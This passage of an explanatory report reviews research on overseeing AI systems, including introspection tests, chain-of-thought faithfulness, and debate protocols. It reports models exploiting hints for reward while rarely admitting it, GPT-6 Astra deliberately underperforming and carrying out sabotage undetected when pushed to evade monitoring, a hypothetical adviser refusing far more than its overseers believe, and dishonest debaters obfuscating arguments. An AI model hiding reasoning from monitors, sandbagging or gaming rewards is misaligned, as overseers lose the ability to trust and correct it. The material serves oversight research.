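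The 100 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3%. Suppose a dangerous internal state occurs on one night in 100, and the adviser reports it 20% of the time when it is present and 3% of the time when it isn't. Only about 6% of its reports would then be correct.

Other researchers have tried the method on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues stopped the injection before asking the question, so the model could detect it only from what remained of its earlier activations.

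| Model and condition | Reported a change when there was one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after chat training | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
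| The same, with a text on how models might introspect | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. For example, Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, and the figures for Qwen2.5 are the average probabilities the model gave to "yes". But the rates show how much the result depends on training and wording. The explanatory text that helped Qwen2.5 reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%. An overseer who asks in only one way could easily miss this ability in a model or overestimate it.

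Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Qwen3 named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Under one strong injection, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models can even detect an injection. They added trials in which the wording of the request pushed the model towards a concept, but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often still reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual, including an unusual request. On the night of the storm, an adviser's report that "something feels wrong" could reflect the weather data rather than a fault in its reasoning.

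Ferrara (2026) reports the most extensive negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from untouched ones with a score of 0.5007, no better than chance. But in the two models he examined most closely, probes on the activations detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence in that answer fell on altered runs, separating them from untouched ones with a score of 0.647.

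*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same for directions associated with pain. These directions changed the model's behaviour and researchers could read them from its activations, but its reporting rate exceeded the rate in control trials only once, by 2.2 percentage points. Since Lindsey's best results came from larger models, these failures may not apply to the most capable systems. But they show that a model's denial is poor evidence that nothing has changed, so an overseer with access to the activations should check them too.

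### What a stated confidence reads

A model's stated confidence is better connected to its internal states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing the activations just after the model's answer could raise or lower the confidence it stated. The model had not yet reached the request for a confidence rating at that point, so it had apparently already begun to assess its answer.

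However, a model's stated confidence only partly reflects its internal signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's activations before an answer predicted both its stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence, though each measure contained information the other lacked. The activations also influenced when the model declined to answer, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.59. A model can thus report and act on a real internal signal that is a weak guide to whether its answer is right. *Don't Ask* (2026) also reports that stated confidence tends to cluster at high values and matches a model's output probabilities only weakly or moderately.

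In long tasks, where small doubts add up, the overseer also needs to know whether a stated confidence covers only the latest step or all the steps so far. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) therefore asks models for both figures after every step. The researchers replaced some of the models' figures with high or low ones, such as 95% or 10%. They concluded that the planted figures influenced later reasoning, but that models monitored their own work poorly as they went along.

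### Testing the written reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought while working on the decision, so the chain of thought may seem more trustworthy than an answer to a questionnaire. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

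In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on twelve open reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged some hints much less often than others. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so an overseer who reads only the answer will miss most of these admissions.

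The exact figures depend on the grader. Three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which makes it hard to tell whether newer models are more faithful than those Anthropic tested. A hint test also shows only whether a model mentions an influence that the testers planted, not whether the rest of its reasoning had any effect. To test that effect, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the answer changed varied considerably between tasks.

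The grid adviser might refuse every request after a storm, yet still write a careful comparison of a 2% risk of a cascade with the cost of waiting. To test whether the comparison affects its decision, the engineers could change the cost of a cascade in its written reasoning from $40 million to $4 million and let it continue. The expected loss falls from $800,000 to $80,000, so a moderately cautious adviser should now reconnect the line rather than spend $1 million on waiting. If it still refuses without correcting the figure, the comparison probably didn't produce the refusal.

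The adviser might also weigh the costs without writing about them. The engineers could test this by varying the costs in their request. If the adviser's decisions change as they should while its written reasoning discusses only the weather, it must be comparing the costs somewhere in its activations.

### When reasoning has to pass through the text

An AI adviser can leave a short comparison out of its written reasoning more easily than a long plan. In an ordinary transformer, each layer works on the results of earlier layers. A model with 60 layers can do many calculations in parallel before it writes the next word, but it can't carry out a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. To do that, it has to write down intermediate results, which then re-enter the network at the first layer.

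An overseer therefore has a better chance of finding the reasoning behind a plan for 200 repairs than behind a quick refusal. But people may not be able to understand what the model writes. The number of steps a model can take without writing also depends on the network's design. It can take more if it passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing a word. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a technique of this kind, called recurrent depth, and that its reasoning is less legible than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

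### What OpenAI reports about monitoring

In 2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

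OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and took this as a sign that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

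These findings come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than how often it does it. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect poorer monitoring. OpenAI says it still aims to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, and that developers also need auditing methods that don't depend on it.

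### Sincere reports in the wrong words

An adviser that reports its internal states as well as it can may still mislead the engineers if its concepts differ from theirs. Lindsey also injected directions with no known meaning. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed them, but it still named ordinary things, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". He suspects it made these names up. The adviser's "something like a cascade" could be a similar guess at how to describe a danger it did detect.

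Models may also be less likely to report concepts that are hard to put into words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the main direction separating the concepts Gemma noticed from those it missed had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how easily a concept could be put into words. If this holds for the adviser, its reports will be least complete for the dangers the engineers know least about.

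A mistranslated word can also distort a report about caution. Suppose the adviser sincerely reports that it refuses whenever the chance of a cascade exceeds 1%. The engineers take this to mean that it refuses whenever the expected loss exceeds $400,000. But of the twenty events in their logs that the adviser would call cascades, the engineers would call only two cascades. A 1% chance of the adviser's event is then a 0.1% chance of theirs, with an expected loss of $40,000 plus the cost of any smaller outages. The adviser would be doing exactly what it reported, yet it would be up to ten times as cautious as the engineers believed. They could discover this by showing it the twenty events and asking which ones it counts as cascades, though that works only for kinds of events that have already happened.

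## Experiments with human judges

A person eventually has to decide how far to believe the AI adviser's forecast and explanation. Experiments with human judges test how well people do this when the adviser has information they lack, and whether a second AI arguing the other side helps.

### How far people believe an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in them. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its output probabilities, which participants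 didn't see.

One group read the models' ordinary explanations. Another read versions that began by describing the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each participant saw a mixture of these versions, regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched that confidence. The table shows calibration error (lower is better) and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

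| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | Separation | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | Separation | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | Separation | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

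People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading ordinary explanations, although the models' output probabilities separated the two fairly well. People also trusted the answers too much. This may be partly because the researchers included unusually many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone used to its normal performance would have expected too much.

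Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make them better judges. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. Across the three models, the separation score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

The matched wording helped, but the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results from the same data, which makes the figures look slightly better than they should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the separation score was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

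Knowing when to doubt the model didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An engineer who learns that the adviser is unsure may likewise have no better estimate to use.

### Words, numbers and the impression of doubt

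Three grades of wording are also too coarse for the grid, because "I am not sure" fits both a 2% and a 4% chance of a cascade, and those chances call for different decisions. If the wording matches the model's confidence, it will repeat any error in that confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average.

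Different readers may also see different amounts of doubt in the same text. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues had three to five people rate each of 240 model outputs, many about decisions such as whether an approaching object was a ship. The raters' agreement on how uncertain an output seemed was 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure probably overstates the disagreement. Most outputs got low uncertainty ratings, which left little variation to agree about, and pairs of raters who had judged at least five of the same outputs reached 0.60 on another measure. A developer who wants the engineers to notice the adviser's doubts should still test the wording on several engineers.

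### Persuasion and accuracy

If length alone can raise confidence, a persuasive system could raise it much further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match the AI systems only when the systems had to write at human speed and length.

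The experiments measured persuasion, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds ended up closer to the truth. For an overseer, they are a strong reason to score judges by their accuracy and not by their conviction. Suppose an engineer reads the adviser's case for 100 claims, of which 60 are true. If she gives each claim 60%, her Brier score is 0.24. If a persuasive explanation moves her to 95% on every claim, her score worsens to

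0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36.

A tester who recorded only how convinced she was would count the explanation as a success.

### Two systems arguing before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Developers can then reward the winner in training. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

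*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, since models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. But those beliefs can be wrong, and because the questions were subjective, the researchers couldn't measure whether the judges became more accurate.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe mixed results in earlier studies. In early experiments by Parrish and colleagues, short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no such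 advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) ran a harder test, using human judges who already held opinions about the factual COVID-19 claims they assessed. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after debate and fell by 1.3 points after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these tests with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each judge chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate with three turns of up to 100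 words per side, and chose again.

| What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same claim | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first change was statistically significant. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain could come from judges losing a false belief without gaining a true one. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right at first and 53 being right afterward, and random guessers would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the researchers include people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In the combined sample, 61.3% of judges were right after reading the debate.

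Combining separate judgements also helped. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A grid operator could therefore ask several engineers to judge a debate separately before discussing it.

The judges' confidence also gave some indication of whether they were right. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. An overseer could act on confident judgements and send the rest for further checks, as long as she measured how often the confident ones were correct.

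### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to replace them with weaker AI systems. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right claim 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards.

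Discussion between copies of the same model introduced another error. In panels of three, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, though with three judges the reversal could have been chance.

Other studies are more favourable to debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also finds a benefit when weak judges use debate to decide which answers to reward. It cites work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap. But the success rate of every method fell as the overseen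 system became stronger. A developer therefore has to test each combination of judge and debater, and retest it when the debaters improve.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In a longer debate, the two sides can narrow a large dispute to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a complex change to a program and another reviews it and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

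This works only if the honest side can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both sides can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and common encryption relies on how hard that is.

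The honest debater can only pick a range at random, and the dishonest one can then divide that range into ten more. If one of the ten parts is false at each step, the honest debater has a 1 in 100,000 chance of following the flaw through five steps. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It arose unplanned in earlier experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

One remedy is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. The honest side can then win efficiently, but for a large program the debaters would have to explain how every piece of the code works, and debate would lose much of its advantage.

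### Giving probabilities to the parts

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claim and its parts, so he doesn't have to find the flaw himself. Alice says whether a probability is too high or too low, and chooses one part to examine further. She can keep breaking that part down until the pieces are small enough for a human judge to decide.

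If Alice says that Bob's probability p for a final piece is too low, she gains 1 − p when the judge finds the piece true and loses p when the judge finds it false. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, she can also gain by spotting that his probability for a claim is inconsistent with the probabilities he gives its parts.

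Suppose Alice claims that the engineers can safely reconnect the line because the insulators are sound, the neighbouring lines can carry the load, and the protective switches will open in time. The claim is true only if all three parts are. In fact one part is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each part a probability of 2/3 and the whole claim 0. Alice picks a part and says that 2/3 is too low. On average she gains

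⅔ × ⅓ − ⅓ × ⅔ = 0.

Alice would also gain nothing by saying "too high". Bob has avoided the trap by being honest about his uncertainty. But he has to give probabilities for combinations of parts as well as for each part. If he treated the parts as independent, his figures would imply a 30% chance that all three were true, and Alice could profit from the conflict with his probability of 0.

Suppose that all three parts are true and Alice knows it, but Bob dishonestly gives the whole claim a 10% probability. To keep his probabilities consistent, he says there is a 90% chance that exactly one part is false, which gives each part a 70% chance of being true. Alice picks any part and says 70% is too low. The judge finds the part true, and Alice gains 0.3. Bob has spread his error of 90 percentage points over three parts, so the error on each is only 30 points. With 100 parts that must all be true,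 the error on each could be as small as 0.9 points, and Alice would gain only 0.009.

The result therefore needs a stability assumption. If the probability of each part is wrong by at most ε, the probability of the whole claim must be wrong by at most

ρε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For three parts that must all be true, ρ is 3. If any two of the three were enough to prevent a cascade, and all three were true, ρ would be 1.5. Bob would then have to put each part at 40% or lower on average to defend his 10%, and Alice could gain at least 0.6.

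With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she can lose even when she is right. In the grid example, the engineers might then pay $1 million to wait when reconnecting was safe. A suitable Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average whether or not her argument is stable.

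The main theorem was wrong in the first version of the paper because of how it defined stability, and three later co-authors found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as each step has few parts. But the proof constructs him using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces him. The result also concerns average payoffs over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any one debate.

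Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol. She added that the work shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

### When the judge lacks the concept

Debate might help the engineers even if they don't share the adviser's concept of a cascade. Suppose two copies of the adviser argue about whether the chance of a cascade is 2%. One points to twenty events in the logs of 1,000 reconnections, and the other replies that only two were cascades. When the engineers go through the other eighteen, they can see that the two sides are using the word differently, even if nobody has defined the adviser's category. A debater could also teach the judge a category through examples before arguing about a new case, as the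 grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles.

The experiments so far give only indirect support for this hope. Most of the judges in the test by Carro and colleagues probably knew little about mirror life, but the debaters could explain it in ordinary words. An unfamiliar topic is much easier for a judge to handle than a category for which no ordinary words exist. If both debaters replace the adviser's category with "cascade", the judge may reach a confident verdict on the wrong question.

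Prover-estimator debate still has this difficulty, because its proof assumes that the judge is right about the smallest pieces. If one of them contains the unfamiliar concept, she has to guess. Training would then reward the debaters for predicting her guess, as it rewards a human simulator. Irving warns that systematic human bias can break debate, though he thinks some protocols may withstand certain kinds of error. Researchers could model her beliefs to correct her verdicts for known mistakes, but that requires cases where she sometimes notices the danger. A larger jury would help only if some of its members had the concept.

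The hopeful answer is therefore more plausible for past events that both sides can point to. The sceptical answer is stronger for a danger with no past cases, because the debaters may never reach a claim that the engineers can check.

Researchers could test the first kind of case by teaching two debaters an artificial category of grid faults and giving the judges a few examples but no definition. Half the judges would then read a debate about new cases, while the other half spent the same time studying more examples. If the debate group sorted the new cases more accurately, they would have learned something from the arguments that judges did not learn from examples alone.
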